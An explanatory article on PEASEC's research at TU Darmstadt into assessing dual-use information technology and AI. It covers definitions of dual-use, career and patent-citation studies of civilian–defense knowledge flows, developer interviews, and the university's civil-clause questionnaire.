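# PEASEC's research on assessing the dual-use of AI and information technology

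## PEASEC and the meanings of dual-use in computing

PEASEC (Science and Technology for Peace and Security) is a research group in the computer science department of the Technical University of Darmstadt, in Germany. Christian Reuter has led it since it began in 2017. Its members study the role of computing in war and peace, and much of their work concerns dual-use. The term covers research or technology that has both civilian and military uses, that people can use for harm as well as benefit, or that can become part of a weapon. Physicists and biologists have argued about dual-use for decades, while computer scientists took it up later. PEASEC's researchers have tried to work out how to recognize and assess it in software.

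Reuter traces the group's origins in his foreword to Riebe's *Technology Assessment of Dual-Use ICTs* (2023), the doctoral dissertation at the center of PEASEC's work on the subject (ICTs are information and communication technologies). In 1979 an Initiative for Disarmament formed at the university. Its members wanted to show how closely science and armament are connected, and they opposed the stationing of medium-range and cruise missiles in Europe. IANUS grew out of the initiative in 1988 as an interdisciplinary working group on science, technology and security. Its acronym is also the Latin name of the two-faced god. IANUS worked mainly on the natural sciences, especially physics. The computer science students expressed their own view through their student council's mascot, which has been a baby holding an assault rifle since 1986, as Riebe, Schmid and Reuter recall in *Creative Uses of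 IT* (2026).

In 2017 IANUS became a looser network of researchers, Reuter's group started work, and Thea Riebe began her doctorate under him. In an interview for TU Darmstadt's *Computer science for peace* (2020), Reuter named only Hamburg and Darmstadt as places in Germany with permanent technical peace research. Riebe had studied peace and conflict research, and her second examiner, Alfred Nordmann, had a background in IANUS and the philosophy of technology. Riebe defended her dissertation in November 2022. PEASEC now lists her as a postdoctoral researcher working on responsible design and human agency in AI systems that support security-critical decisions.

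### Three definitions

In its oldest sense, "dual-use" describes things with both civilian and military applications. This usage comes from nuclear physics and arms control, where the same research leads to power stations and bombs. In export law, the European Union still applies this definition to goods, software and technology, as do the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among states to align their export controls. Because nuclear work has high technical barriers, regulators were concerned with states and wanted to protect national security.

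Biologists needed a different definition of dual-use. Gene editing and virus research advanced quickly in the 2000s, using materials and methods far more accessible than those of nuclear physics, and concern shifted from armies to terrorists and laboratory accidents. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the term "dual-use research of concern" for life-science research that has a clearly beneficial purpose but that someone could easily misapply to do harm. It took the idea from a US biosecurity advisory board, whose 2007 definition named threats to public health, crops, animals and the environment. The term applies whether or not the person doing the harm is a soldier. Riebe connects this definition with "human security", the view that security policy should protect people and not only states.

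The definition that turns on weapons is the work of a philosopher of science, John Forge. The ethicist David Resnik had complained that nobody had a definition wide enough to take in the real dangers and narrow enough to enforce. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, answered with one that covers knowledge, technology and artefacts. An item of any of these kinds is dual-use in either of two cases:

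- there is a sufficiently high risk that someone can use it to design or produce a weapon;
- there is a sufficiently great threat that someone can use it in an improvised weapon.

In both cases, weapons development must not be the item's intended or primary purpose. One of his examples is a technique for spraying fine droplets of a bacterium that controls gypsy moths. The same technique can be used to spray anthrax, because the two bacteria are very similar.

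By "threat" Forge means that some group intends the bad use, while "risk" requires only some likelihood that the findings will end up in the design of a weapon. Threats change, so the same object can be dual-use in one place and year and not in another. Car bombs were a smaller threat in Northern Ireland when he wrote than ten years before, and he assumed that they were no threat in Iceland. He also excludes things so common that nobody can control their supply. Ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer also used in homemade bombs, still counts because some countries regulate it. Forge admits that this test is loose, since it is unclear how hard a government must try before it can say that it cannot regulate something. He also counts every new weapon as a bad use, including those that friendly states develop for their own defense. This is a large assumption for a definition meant to guide regulators,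 because most of them work for states that have armies.

### One program under each definition

A university team might write a program that finds people and vehicles in camera images so that cars can brake for pedestrians, and then put the program online for free.

Under the civilian-military definition, the program is dual-use because it can do part of the work of a weapon that selects its own targets, which has to detect, identify and track them. The program would also be dual-use if an army only fitted the braking system to its supply trucks, even though that would leave nobody worse off.

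The benefit-harm definition concerns how easily someone could misapply the program and with what effect, whether or not the military is involved. For example, a police force might connect it to street cameras and follow demonstrators through a city, which would be harmful even though both the program and its use are civilian. How much concern this deserves depends on how much work remains before the program could be used this way, since identifying a person takes further work beyond detecting one. The WHO wrote its definition for the life sciences only, so applying it to software extends it, as Riebe does for computing in general.

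For Forge, the trucks and the street cameras don't matter because they aren't weapons. If the team has found a new way to pick out small moving vehicles from the air, weapons designers may well build on it, so the research is dual-use. If the team has only reprogrammed a known method, the research probably isn't dual-use. Whether the finished program is dual-use as a part for a homemade armed drone depends on whether some group nearby wants to build one. Forge's test also gives an awkward result once free copies are everywhere. Nobody can then regulate the supply, so there is little point in classifying the program as dual-use, even if armed groups are using it.

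Calling software "dual-use" conveys little unless the speaker specifies a definition. Riebe keeps all the definitions, reasoning that computing has cases of each kind.

### Is information technology dual-use at all?

Almost any program passes the civilian-military test, which is close to the main point of an objection by Herbert Lin, an American specialist in cyber policy. Lin's *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons* (2016) begins with how much depends on computers, including payrolls, inventories, the delivery of food, water and energy, and modern weapons. According to Riebe, Lin concludes that information technology (IT) should not count as dual-use in the way that physics, chemistry and biology do. On this view, communication and information are general-purpose, a control regime for them like the existing ones is hard to imagine, and IT is not directly harmful in itself.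 Elisa Harris, who edited the volume containing Lin's chapter, reaches a compatible conclusion in *Concluding Observations*, which ranks nuclear technology as the easiest to govern and cyber technology as the hardest, with biology in between.

Riebe and colleagues concede that IT lacks a potential for direct harm comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction. They note that US law does not include cyber weapons in its definition of such weapons, even though sabotage of critical infrastructure could kill many people. They reply that IT can still be a weapon or a component of one, and that people in the field do run into the problem. Both in 2026 and in the textbook chapter *Dual-Use Information Technology* (2024), they cite a survey by Shannon Oltmann in which 11% of senior editors of engineering and technology journals said they had dealt with dual-use questions.

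The survey is weak support, because eleven percent is a small share and Riebe notes in the dissertation that it is unclear how much of computer science Oltmann's category of "engineering and technology" covers. The history of regulation is better evidence. States have controlled encryption products as dual-use goods for decades, and in 2013 the Wassenaar members added software for breaking into computers. Rules for particular kinds of IT are therefore possible, if messy. The reply does not show that anyone could govern IT as a whole, and Riebe doesn't try to. She holds that whether an innovation has good or bad effects depends on its features and its area of application, which means judging technologies one at a time.

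Lin's worry also applies at that smaller scale. Reuter told TU Darmstadt that dual-use is an especially hard problem in IT because people can still change software fairly easily and adapt it to other purposes. An assessment of the pedestrian detector as released may therefore be of little use for a version that someone else retrains a year later. Mahfoud and colleagues (2018) would drop the term "dual use" for a related reason. Writing about neuroscience in *The limits of dual use*, they argue that the term assumes a simple line between civilian and military work that no longer exists. They want regulators to name specific harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and the military instead. For the detector, regulators would write rules about following demonstrators rather than classify the software itself. The proposal is attractive, but someone would still have to anticipate the harmful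 uses.

### Foreseeing effects

Technology assessment tries to anticipate how a technology will affect society. It began in the United States in the 1960s, and Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995. The German parliament and several others have such offices today. Riebe takes her account of the field from the German philosopher Armin Grunwald, who says its practical aims are to advise policymakers, inform public debate, and help shape the technology itself. Assessors distinguish effects the makers intended from those they did not, and expected effects from unexpected ones. Dual-use counts as an unintended side effect in this scheme.

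The precautionary principle underlies much of this work. Under this principle, when a decision could do grave or irreversible harm, one should take protective measures without waiting for science to settle cause and effect. The philosopher Hans Jonas put it as a rule that, given an optimistic and a pessimistic forecast, the pessimistic one should guide the decision. The rule fits a virus that might escape from a laboratory better than it fits general-purpose software, because someone can imagine a pessimistic scenario for almost any program, and the rule includes no threshold for how likely that scenario must be. Forge's "sufficiently high" risk is at least an attempt at a threshold, although he puts no number on it.

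Timing is also a problem, which David Collingridge described in 1980 and is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, its makers can change it easily, but nobody can foresee what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, changing it has become expensive, difficult and slow. Before release, the team behind the pedestrian detector could decide which objects the program should recognize, or whether to publish it at all, but could only guess who would use it. Five years later, the team may know exactly who uses it, but carmakers will have built the program into their cars.

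The Collingridge dilemma has no solution, so Riebe and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment throughout research and development and matching the measures to the stage. At the start, when a ban would be premature, they recommend education and awareness for researchers. Once there is a product to control, they recommend legal instruments such as export controls. Following the German scholars Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt, they also hold that no assessment can remove a technology's double character. The realistic aim is to identify particular harmful uses and prevent them.

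In *Monitoring new and emerging technologies in order to prevent extremism* (2025), Büscher and Kusche question whether technology assessment is the right tool for assessing dual-use. They point out that the field developed around side effects and has hardly discussed people who use technology to do damage. Society does not want the results of a terrorist's actions, but the terrorist intends them, so it is misleading to class them as unintended effects. They also find the term dual-use too narrow for IT, because it suggests that responsible developers can easily see how their work could be misused. They want assessors to ask what a technology would allow someone with bad intentions to do. Such people are rarely available for interviews, so in practice the method relies on asking experts. The criticism applies more to Riebe's scheme, which classes dual-use as a side effect, than to her awareness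 of the problem, since she adopted Forge's definition partly because it includes terrorists.

Philippi (2026), a philosopher at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, argues in *Technikfolgenabschätzung in der ‚Zeitenwende‘* that technology assessment has to include military technology if it is to live up to its own democratic aims. "Zeitenwende", a historic turning point, was Chancellor Olaf Scholz's word for the situation after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and civilian and military research in Germany have moved closer together since then. Philippi sees the line between them fading for technical reasons too. Enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas powerful computers are widely available, and developers now build sensors and AI as modules that others can recombine. Assessing military technology also carries a risk, because a careful forecast of what a weapon would do is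 useful to the people planning to use it. Her example is Herman Kahn, whose studies of the consequences of nuclear attack also contributed to nuclear strategy.

### The question of the dissertation

Riebe's main question is how to assess the dual-use risks of information and communication technologies. She starts from a scheme by the biosecurity expert Jonathan Tucker, who listed monitoring, technology assessment and governance as successive steps. In her version, assessment is the whole process and consists of monitoring, governance and design. She added design because the people who build a system also shape how society will use it.

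The scheme covers eight published studies, and each of its parts relies mainly on one of the definitions. Monitoring uses the civilian-military definition. One of its studies uses LinkedIn to track career moves between defense and civilian employers, and another tracks citations between AI patents and weapons patents. Governance uses the weapons definition, and its studies cover the United Nations debate on autonomous weapon systems and the American export rules for encryption. Design uses the definition based on benefit and harm. Its four studies, half of the total, all concern the use of open source intelligence (OSINT), the collection and analysis of publicly available data, to detect cyberattacks. They cover the values at stake, the working practices of Germany's public computer emergency response teams, the attitudes of the German population, and a functioning alert system.

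## Measuring how AI and know-how move between civilian and defense work

Riebe's two monitoring studies measure how much knowledge moves between civilian and defense work. Economists call this movement diffusion, or spillover when the receiving side benefits. Governments often defend military research budgets by pointing to know-how that flows back to civilian companies, and the internet is a well-known example. With AI, the concern is mostly about the opposite direction, because civilian companies do most of the research and armies may adopt the results.

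### Careers on LinkedIn

Researchers usually measure diffusion through patents, which leave a public record. But companies don't patent everything, young fields have few patents, and much of what engineers know moves only when they change jobs. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020), in *Measuring Spillover Effects from Defense to Civilian Sectors*, therefore looked at careers. They searched LinkedIn for people in Germany who worked, or had worked, for the arms companies Hensoldt, Krauss-Maffei Wegmann or Rheinmetall.

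The LinkedIn search returned 1,100 profiles, and the researchers coded the first 513 by hand. They counted every position, except internships, that someone held for more than six months between January 2009 and March 2019. This gave 1,926 positions at 113 companies. The sample isn't random, since LinkedIn's ranking determined which profiles came first.

Each position counted as civilian or defense depending on the employer. A company counted as a defense company if arms made up more than half of its sales, or if it sold more than $840 million worth of arms a year, which put it among the world's 100 largest arms producers. The second rule includes some companies whose business is mainly civilian, such as Airbus, which builds both airliners and military aircraft. Unless the coders treated Airbus's divisions as separate companies, an engineer who moved between them did not count as moving between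 civilian and defense work.

The researchers then calculated a ratio, v, for each person by dividing their number of defense positions by their total number of positions. Someone with three defense jobs and one civilian job has a v of 0.75. The researchers sorted the sample into three groups by this ratio.

| Group | v | People | Average number of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defense | 1 | 257 | 3.24 |
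| At least half defense | 0.5 to below 1 | 154 | 4.02 |
| Mostly civilian | below 0.5 | 102 | 4.61 |

These averages are reported as job changes, but they must be positions held, because 1,926 positions divided by 513 people gives 3.75, the reported average number of changes. The published significance test is also flawed, because an F value of 18.13 would give a far smaller p-value than the reported 0.0071, but the differences between the groups are too large to be chance.

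Riebe and colleagues read the pattern as evidence that little knowledge spills over from defense to civilian work. They had expected this because Jon Schmid had argued in 2017 that the defense industry's culture, market structure and policy environment keep its technologies from spreading. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2021) put the finding more strongly in a German summary for a peace research magazine, writing that employees of arms suppliers moved into civilian research significantly less often than people who had worked mainly in the civilian sector.

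The clearest measure of movement between defense and civilian work is the number of people with a ratio below 1. These 256 people, half the sample, had held both a job at a German arms company and a civilian job within about ten years. The averages count all positions, so they cannot show how often anyone moved into civilian research. Nobody has said what share would count as high or low, and it is hard to see why half should count as low.

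The study also left measuring the direction of the moves to future work. This is a serious gap in a study of spillover from defense to civilian industry, and some of its figures suggest that many moves went the other way. About 69% of the sample, or roughly 350 people, gave "Defense and Space" as their current industry. Even if they include all 257 people in the all-defense group, nearly 100 others had held a civilian job and now worked in defense or space. Most of those people had presumably brought civilian know-how into defense companies.

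The difference in job counts also has an arithmetical explanation. Everyone in the sample has at least one defense job, because that was the condition for inclusion. If each of a person's other jobs has a 70% chance of being in defense, whoever the person is, then someone with two jobs has a 70% chance of being in the all-defense group. With three jobs the chance is 49% (0.7 × 0.7), and with five it is 24%. People with more jobs are less likely to be in the all-defense group because they have had more chances to take a civilian job, so the group's average job count will be low even if defense workers change jobs as often as everyone else.

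The effect could explain the whole result. If the number of further jobs per person follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with the sample's average of 2.75, the all-defense group should average about 2.9 positions and everyone else about 4.4. The actual averages are 3.2 and 4.3, a smaller gap than chance alone would produce.

The size of the all-defense group is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. Everyone in the sample had at least one defense job. Setting aside one such job per person, about 60% of the positions were in defense. If people had drawn these other jobs at random at that rate, about a third of them would have had all-defense careers, but half did, so people do tend to stay on one side. However, the 513 people held 807 positions at the three sampled companies alone, so promotions within a defense company such as Rheinmetall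 probably account for some of this tendency.

A comparison with people who had never worked in defense would have helped, since even the mostly civilian group consists of people who have worked for an arms company. The paper includes a control group of 62 people from civilian research companies but reports no average for them. It also notes that the study could not measure how much knowledge a person carries from one job to the next. A radar engineer who becomes a sales manager at a carmaker counts the same as one who goes on to design the carmaker's sensors.

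### Patent citations

In the second study, *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) returned to patents and looked only at AI. A patent has to state what is new in an invention, so it cites similar earlier patents. Researchers treat each citation as a sign that knowledge passed from the older invention to the newer one. The sign is imperfect, since applicants also cite patents because they are famous or because the rules require it. A patent citation network uses these citations to link patents, patent classes or companies.

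PEASEC researchers identified AI and weapons patents by the classes that patent offices assign to every invention. They used G06N for AI, which covers computing systems based on specific computational models, such as neural networks, and F41 (weapons) and F42 (ammunition) for weapons. In the European database Espacenet, they found 5,365 patents in these classes from EU countries, dated from January 2008 to June 2018. Only 724 of them cited other patents, with 2,438 citations in total: 1,890 by weapons patents, 524 by AI patents and 24 of unknown origin.

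None of the weapons patents cited an AI patent, or vice versa. Schmid and colleagues concluded that AI had not diffused directly into weapons patents, contrary to the common view that AI moves easily from civilian to military industry because it is intangible.

Finding no citations of AI patents is still consistent with a small true rate. If weapons patents cite AI patents at a true rate r, and the citations are independent, the chance of finding none among 1,890 is (1 − r) to the power of 1,890, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.16%. The data therefore exclude, at the 95% level, a rate above roughly one citation in 600. The citations are not independent, however, because one patent makes several and one company files many similar patents. If the 1,890 citations carry only as much information as 500 independent ones, the upper limit rises to 0.6%. Direct citations are rare under either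 assumption.

How well these results measure AI in weapons depends on the patent classes used. G06N covers computational models, while many applications have their own classes. The class is so narrow that even AI patents cited another G06N patent only 14.6% of the time. The pedestrian detector from the earlier example might well be classified under image analysis, and a drone that uses it under aircraft. If a company files a patent for a target-recognizing gun sight only under gun sights, and cites only older gun sights and image-analysis patents, these data won't show that it uses AI. Kim, Lee and Sohn's 2016 study of drones used all of G06, the much broader computing class. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that they left out advanced robotics and aviation.

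Some inventions never reach the public database. Germany allows secret patents for inventions that involve state secrets, as an adviser at a regional patent center pointed out to the researchers in an interview. Companies can also keep an invention as a trade secret. European patent law excludes mathematical methods as such and grants patents on software only if it has a "technical character", which makes many algorithms hard to patent.

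### The German company network

The researchers also sorted the German patents by company, using the same rule for defense companies as in the LinkedIn study. A link here means that a company cited another company's patent or one of its own. This test is better in one respect, because it can detect an arms company that builds on civilian AI without filing the result as a weapon.

| Link | AI patents | Weapons patents |
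|---|---|---|
| Civilian company cites civilian company | 93 | 72 |
| Defense company cites civilian company | 12 | 0 |
| Civilian company cites defense company | 3 | 101 |
| Defense company cites defense company | 1 | 522 |

The total is 804 links. The journal article gives 724 patents, but Riebe writes in the overview of her dissertation that the study analyzed 804 patents, which seems to be a mix-up with the number of links.

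Schmid and colleagues describe the network as showing "almost no diffusion" between civilian and military companies. They discuss the three links in which civilian companies cite defense companies' AI patents, and the single link between two defense companies (Airbus citing Lockheed Martin). They do not discuss the 12 links in which defense companies cite civilian AI, which are all but one of the 13 AI links that defense companies made. The numbers are tiny, and an AI patent held by an arms company is not a weapon, but these links are consistent with the view that defense companies get their AI from civilian ones.

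The weapons column also contains more citations between civilian and defense companies than the summary suggests. Civilian companies' weapons patents cited defense companies 101 times and other civilian companies 72 times. TRW Airbag Systems, one of the best-connected applicants in the network, is a good example of the overlap, since a small explosive charge inflates an airbag. Across both columns, 116 of the 804 links, or 14%, connect a civilian company with a defense company. Self-citation also lowers this share, because Rheinmetall alone cited its own patents 231 times. Acosta, Coronado and Marín had earlier found a similar share for German military patents, where 16.8% of the citations came from civilian patents.

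The patent study supports the narrow conclusion that, up to mid-2018, European weapons patents hardly ever cited patents on AI models. It does not support the broader conclusion that Riebe's dissertation draws from the two studies together, that innovation passes between the civilian and military sectors only "in a very limited way".

### Different values for civilian and military AI

In a separate study in the same article, Schmid and colleagues examined whether civilian and military projects stress the same values, which would matter if a project moved from one side to the other. The European Union published non-binding ethics guidelines for Trustworthy AI in 2019. As Riebe and colleagues summarize them, the guidelines ask that AI be lawful, ethical and robust, and they rest on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. They also set out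 seven requirements that are more concrete, including human oversight, privacy and transparency.

The researchers chose Fraunhofer IOSB, a research institute for optics and image analysis that has both civilian and military business units and is one of the main institutes for military research in Germany. They took 13 documents from its website, including web pages, a product flyer and scientific articles. Seven were about military work, such as camouflage and drone swarms, and six were about civilian work, such as surgery and automated driving. They coded passages by hand and counted words associated with each value.

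| Value | Mentions in military documents | Mentions in civilian documents |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 13 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 50 | 25 |
| Explainability | 7 | 76 |

According to PEASEC's research, military projects give more weight to robustness and accuracy, and civilian projects more to explainability. This is plausible because a battlefield sensor has to work in bad conditions, while a surgeon wants to know why an assistant system gives a warning.

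The evidence for it is weak, however. The table gives raw counts without the length of the documents. The civilian documents appear to be longer, since the 25 categories add up to 2,132 mentions in them and 1,069 in the military ones. Relative to those totals, the gaps in robustness and accuracy grow, while the gap in explainability shrinks from a factor of eleven to about five. All three differences remain after this rough correction, but with so few documents, the subject of a single one can determine a count. For example, one of the military articles is about reconstructing buildings in three dimensions from images, and any article on measurement will mention accuracy often.

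The paper also treats two civilian documents as military. Document D11, an article on planning a car's path in automated driving, is classed as civilian in the paper's own list. The text cites it as an example of robustness in military work, and a page later as the civilian document that stresses explainability most. The text also treats D1, a web page on the institute's civilian AI work, as military. If these errors also entered the counts, they could matter a good deal for robustness, which has only 14 mentions in total.

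Another doubt is that some of the 76 mentions may have nothing to do with explainability. The quotation they use from D11 praises a method for its "expressiveness", which they read as explainability. In path planning, the word normally means that a method can represent many different paths, not that a person can understand its choice.

The paper acknowledges that the 13 documents are not representative and that no value belongs to only one sector. Its recommendation that the EU add sector-specific guidance does not depend on the counts. The paper also objects that the guidelines overlook companies with both civilian and military customers. Fraunhofer IOSB supports this objection, because knowledge can pass between its civilian and military units without a patent citation or a change of employer, so neither of the other two methods would detect it.

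### Commercial AI in defense since then

The patent data end in 2018 and the career data in early 2019, before companies sold general-purpose language models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the clearest recent evidence that civilian AI matters to armies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

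In September 2026 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

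The dispute is about the terms on which a military customer may use a finished civilian product. Both of PEASEC's methods miss such use because it need not involve a new patent or an engineer changing employer. Schmid and colleagues acknowledged among their limitations that companies can buy machine learning as a service instead of developing their own. This was a minor caveat about patent data in 2022, but it is probably the main way today's commercial models enter defense work.

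The finding covers European patents up to 2018, so an American dispute in 2026 cannot refute it. The German picture is more mixed. The national academy of science and engineering, acatech, describes high hurdles for civilian start-ups and smaller companies that want to sell to the armed forces, including late opportunities for testing and heavy compliance requirements. Procurement rules also favor established suppliers. These barriers fit Jon Schmid's account of a closed industry, although acatech also sees investors becoming more open to defense and dual-use technology.

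AI has reached German weapons. A photograph in Chatham House's 2026 research paper on defense investment and the AI race shows AI strike drones at an innovation center of the German armed forces in February 2026. Their maker, Helsing, is a defense company, so the drones alone are not enough to determine how much of their software began in civilian research. That would require tracing where Helsing's engineers came from and which published models and methods they built on. Researchers could use the LinkedIn method to trace the engineers' backgrounds if they recorded the order of people's jobs.

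Based on their own results, Schmid and colleagues similarly advised assessors to look beyond patents to other places where companies and research institutes exchange knowledge. The EU has a tool, TIM Dual-use, that searches scientific abstracts, patents and descriptions of EU-funded projects for dual-use research. It would not detect an army's subscription to a commercial model. To find such subscriptions, assessors would need procurement contracts and their terms of use, many of which governments keep secret.

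## What developers and students think, and Darmstadt's questionnaire for researchers

Early in a project, assessing dual-use is mostly up to the people building the technology. PEASEC has studied how developers and students think about dual-use, and TU Darmstadt has a procedure for asking its own researchers about it.

### Developers of self-driving cars

In *Vision or Threat* (2022), Schwartz, Guntrum and Reuter report on 25 interviews with people who work on autonomous driving. The interviews took place between July and December 2020, and all but one of the interviewees lived in Germany. About half worked for research institutions, and most of the others for start-ups, carmakers or their suppliers.

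Fifteen of the 25 interviewees said they had already thought about dual-use, but seven of these had given it little or no thought in connection with their own work, leaving eight who had. Yet ten were aware that the military could use their research, or was already using it, at least to some extent. This number may be higher because the interviewers raised the idea that civilian technology can serve military purposes before asking about each person's own research, so some people may have made the connection during the interview.

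A second paper from the same interviews covers the technologies. According to PEASEC's summary, 24 of the 25 interviewees could name at least one technology from autonomous driving that might be transferred to military use. Twelve named sensors and eleven named environmental perception, the software that works out what is around the vehicle. Only five named algorithms and three named AI, although perception software depends on both. Sensors and perception came up most because a weapon, like a self-driving car, has to locate objects precisely and identify them correctly. Eleven interviewees considered the car itself a potential weapon, since someone could drive it into a crowd or load it with dangerous chemicals.

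Almost everyone could see a military use once asked, but far fewer had looked for one in their own work. Most of them clearly had the expertise but lacked a reason to think about it.

Schwartz and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the work is divided. Autonomous driving combines many specialties, from radar to cloud computing, and people who build one component may find it hard to imagine what others will do with it. One interviewee described being "only a very small part of the big picture". The subject also rarely comes up at work. Two people said their team had a strong culture of debate about such questions, and seven exchanged information about dual-use with colleagues, in one case about once a year. One person had never seen a section on dual-use in a funding application.

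Some interviewees also gave reasons for not addressing the matter. One said that other researchers would develop the same technology anyway. Another was glad that somebody else made the decisions about working with the military.

Schwartz and colleagues saw no effect of workplace compliance guidelines on awareness. Fourteen people said their employer had such guidelines, nine didn't know, one said there were none, and one said the employer was introducing them. The researchers still recommend new guidelines, including a questionnaire on dual-use. The existing ones mostly concern laws and technical standards, so the finding is only weak evidence about guidelines that do cover dual-use. With 25 interviews, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

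People in the field are probably less aware of dual-use than the sample suggests. The researchers found people through personal contacts, recommendations and internet searches, and 47 of the 72 they approached declined or never replied. The invitation described the research, so those who accepted were probably more interested in dual-use than their colleagues. People with military customers may have been especially reluctant to talk to peace researchers, and only one interviewee worked directly with the German armed forces. Only two of the 25 interviewees were women. The interviews also took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed how German engineers feel about defense work.

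### Students

PEASEC has less evidence on students. Volunteers do much of Germany's civil protection work, but the country has few people who could respond to a large cyberattack, so one idea is to create a volunteer force for cybersecurity. In a study published in 2023, Jasmin Haunschild, Leon Jung and Christian Reuter interviewed 11 computer science students about what might lead them to join such a force and how they saw the ethical issues. According to the summary on PEASEC's website, the students were "largely unaware" of possible dilemmas over security flaws and national cybersecurity interests.

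Such a dilemma could arise if a volunteer repairing a hospital's network found a previously unknown flaw. Telling the manufacturer would help protect everyone who uses the product, but an intelligence service might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it to break into other computers.

In PEASEC's 2024 textbook chapter, Riebe and colleagues cite these interviews for the claim that the ethical and dual-use risks of AI are "more concerning to students". In 2026, Riebe and colleagues cite them for the claim that students are aware of these risks. But the study's summary does not mention AI, and its finding about security flaws suggests the opposite. Even if some of the 11 students brought up AI, a few remarks in interviews about a volunteer force would be weak evidence of what students in general know.

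*Teaching Peace Informatics* (Reuter, Riebe and colleagues, 2024) describes a course on information technology for peace and security that the group has offered since the winter of 2018/19. Between 50 and 150 students attend the lecture, from both computer science and peace and conflict research. In the exercises they apply the concepts to real cases and often explain their own field to students from the other discipline.

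In the first four winters, students gave the lecture average grades between 1.67 and 1.89, on the German scale where 1 is best. Computer science students often remarked that it was their first course with no "right or wrong", and some wanted it to cover more technology and less about society. Dual-use assessments rarely have a single correct answer either, and these students had little practice with such questions. The grades only measure how much students liked the course. To find out whether it helps them recognize dual-use in their own projects, the group would have to test them before and after the course.

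The course is also an elective for computer science students, so it presumably attracts those who already care about the subject. PEASEC (2024) has since introduced Computer Science and Society, a compulsory course for all computer science bachelor's students. It will reach people who would not choose a course on war and peace, although dual-use can be only one of its many topics.

### The civil clause and its eight questions

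A civil clause is a university's commitment to do research only for peaceful or civilian purposes. Riebe and colleagues cite a campaign group's count of 76 German universities that have made one. TU Darmstadt's first such commitment, made in 1973, concerned only where research money came from. The present clause, which the university's senate adopted in 2012, covers teaching as well as research. Many universities made only a declaration, but TU Darmstadt agreed on a procedure in 2014, with a questionnaire to help researchers assess their own projects.

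The team behind the pedestrian detector might plan a follow-up project to make the program work at night with thermal cameras. Suppose a carmaker pays 60% of the costs, and a company that sells vehicle sensors to the army pays 40%. The contract allows the sensor company to delay publication by up to a year. The team might fill in the questionnaire like this:

| Question (shortened) | The team's answer |
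|---|---|
| 1. Is this basic research? | No, the partners want a working system |
| 2. Does it have a peaceful intent? | Yes, to prevent accidents |
| 3. Does it serve a civilian purpose? | Yes |
| 4. If a military purpose is possible, does the project aim at anything other than better protection, supply, intelligence or immediate defense? | No, but military use is possible |
| 5. Does the project's design give these applications a peaceful intent? | Not yet |
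| 6. Is the funder a military organization, close to one, or a company that sells to the military? | Yes, one of the two |
| 7. Could the team become financially or structurally dependent on this funder? | Possibly, at 40% of the budget |
| 8. Does an agreement allow someone to delay or prohibit publication because of military secrecy? | Unclear |

The question about military purposes is the hardest. An army could use the program to stop its truck drivers from running people over, which counts as protection, or to aim a gun turret at people. The question covers only the project's aims, not every use its results make possible, so the team can truthfully answer that it has no such plans. Military intelligence is also listed among the milder purposes, even though it includes finding targets.

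In designing the program, the team could train it only on road scenes and have it warn the driver without reporting where each person is. The sensor company could undo these precautions if it received the source code and retrained the program.

The answer to the question about publication depends on why the results would be delayed. Companies often want time to file a patent first, which has nothing to do with military secrecy. If the company could hold back results because the army wants them kept secret, the answer would be yes. The team would have to settle this before signing the contract.

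If a project appears to be of concern, the university's ethics committee considers it and votes on an advisory recommendation to the university's administration. In this case, the committee might recommend limiting the delay to patent applications, or finding another funder for part of the 40%. Riebe and colleagues give no rule for how many worrying answers make a project a concern. They stress that the procedure is meant to support researchers, not to "name-and-shame" them.

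The questionnaire is better at finding ties to the military than at judging what a technology can do. If the carmaker paid for everything, the answers about funding and secrecy would raise no concern, even if the team put the same program online and an arms company downloaded it. A project to help the police follow people through a city would probably count as civilian, so the questionnaire would identify little of the harm the project could do to demonstrators. In practice, the procedure mostly follows the civilian-military definition of dual-use. Its main value may be that it prompts researchers to think about military uses, since many of the car developers could name one once somebody asked.

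Riebe and colleagues also use a model of ethical deliberation by Jan Gogoll and colleagues, which sorts decisions about software by who makes them. Legislators decide which technologies a society wants and under what conditions. Companies decide what to build and sell. Developers make the remaining choices, such as which AI model or database to use, and some of these can have far-reaching effects. In the night-vision project, export rules are a legal matter and the deal with the sensor company is a business matter, while the team picks the training images.

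In this model, most ethical questions are settled before developers start work, which fits the accounts of the interviewees who felt far removed from the eventual use of their components. Because the model could easily become an excuse, Riebe and colleagues add that developers can use their expert knowledge to influence the legal and business decisions. University researchers are better placed to do this than most employees because they often help choose their own funders.

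### The dispute over civil clauses

Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, critics have called on German universities to reform or abolish their civil clauses, arguing that the clauses make it harder to equip the armed forces. Riebe and colleagues accept that the military is democratically legitimate and needs equipment for defense and peacekeeping.

An older objection is that a clause limits academic freedom, because it can cost researchers funding and keep them from legal work they want to do. One of the car developers personally rejected arms development but did not want a university commission to decide whether others could do it. Academic freedom can also be used to argue against political pressure for military research. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024) wrote *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* for a joint committee of the German Research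 Foundation (DFG) and the national academy of sciences, Leopoldina. In the preface, the presidents of the two organizations describe demands to revise the commitments to peaceful research and to expand research with both civilian and military uses. They call these demands politically understandable but warn that research must not become a "political pawn".

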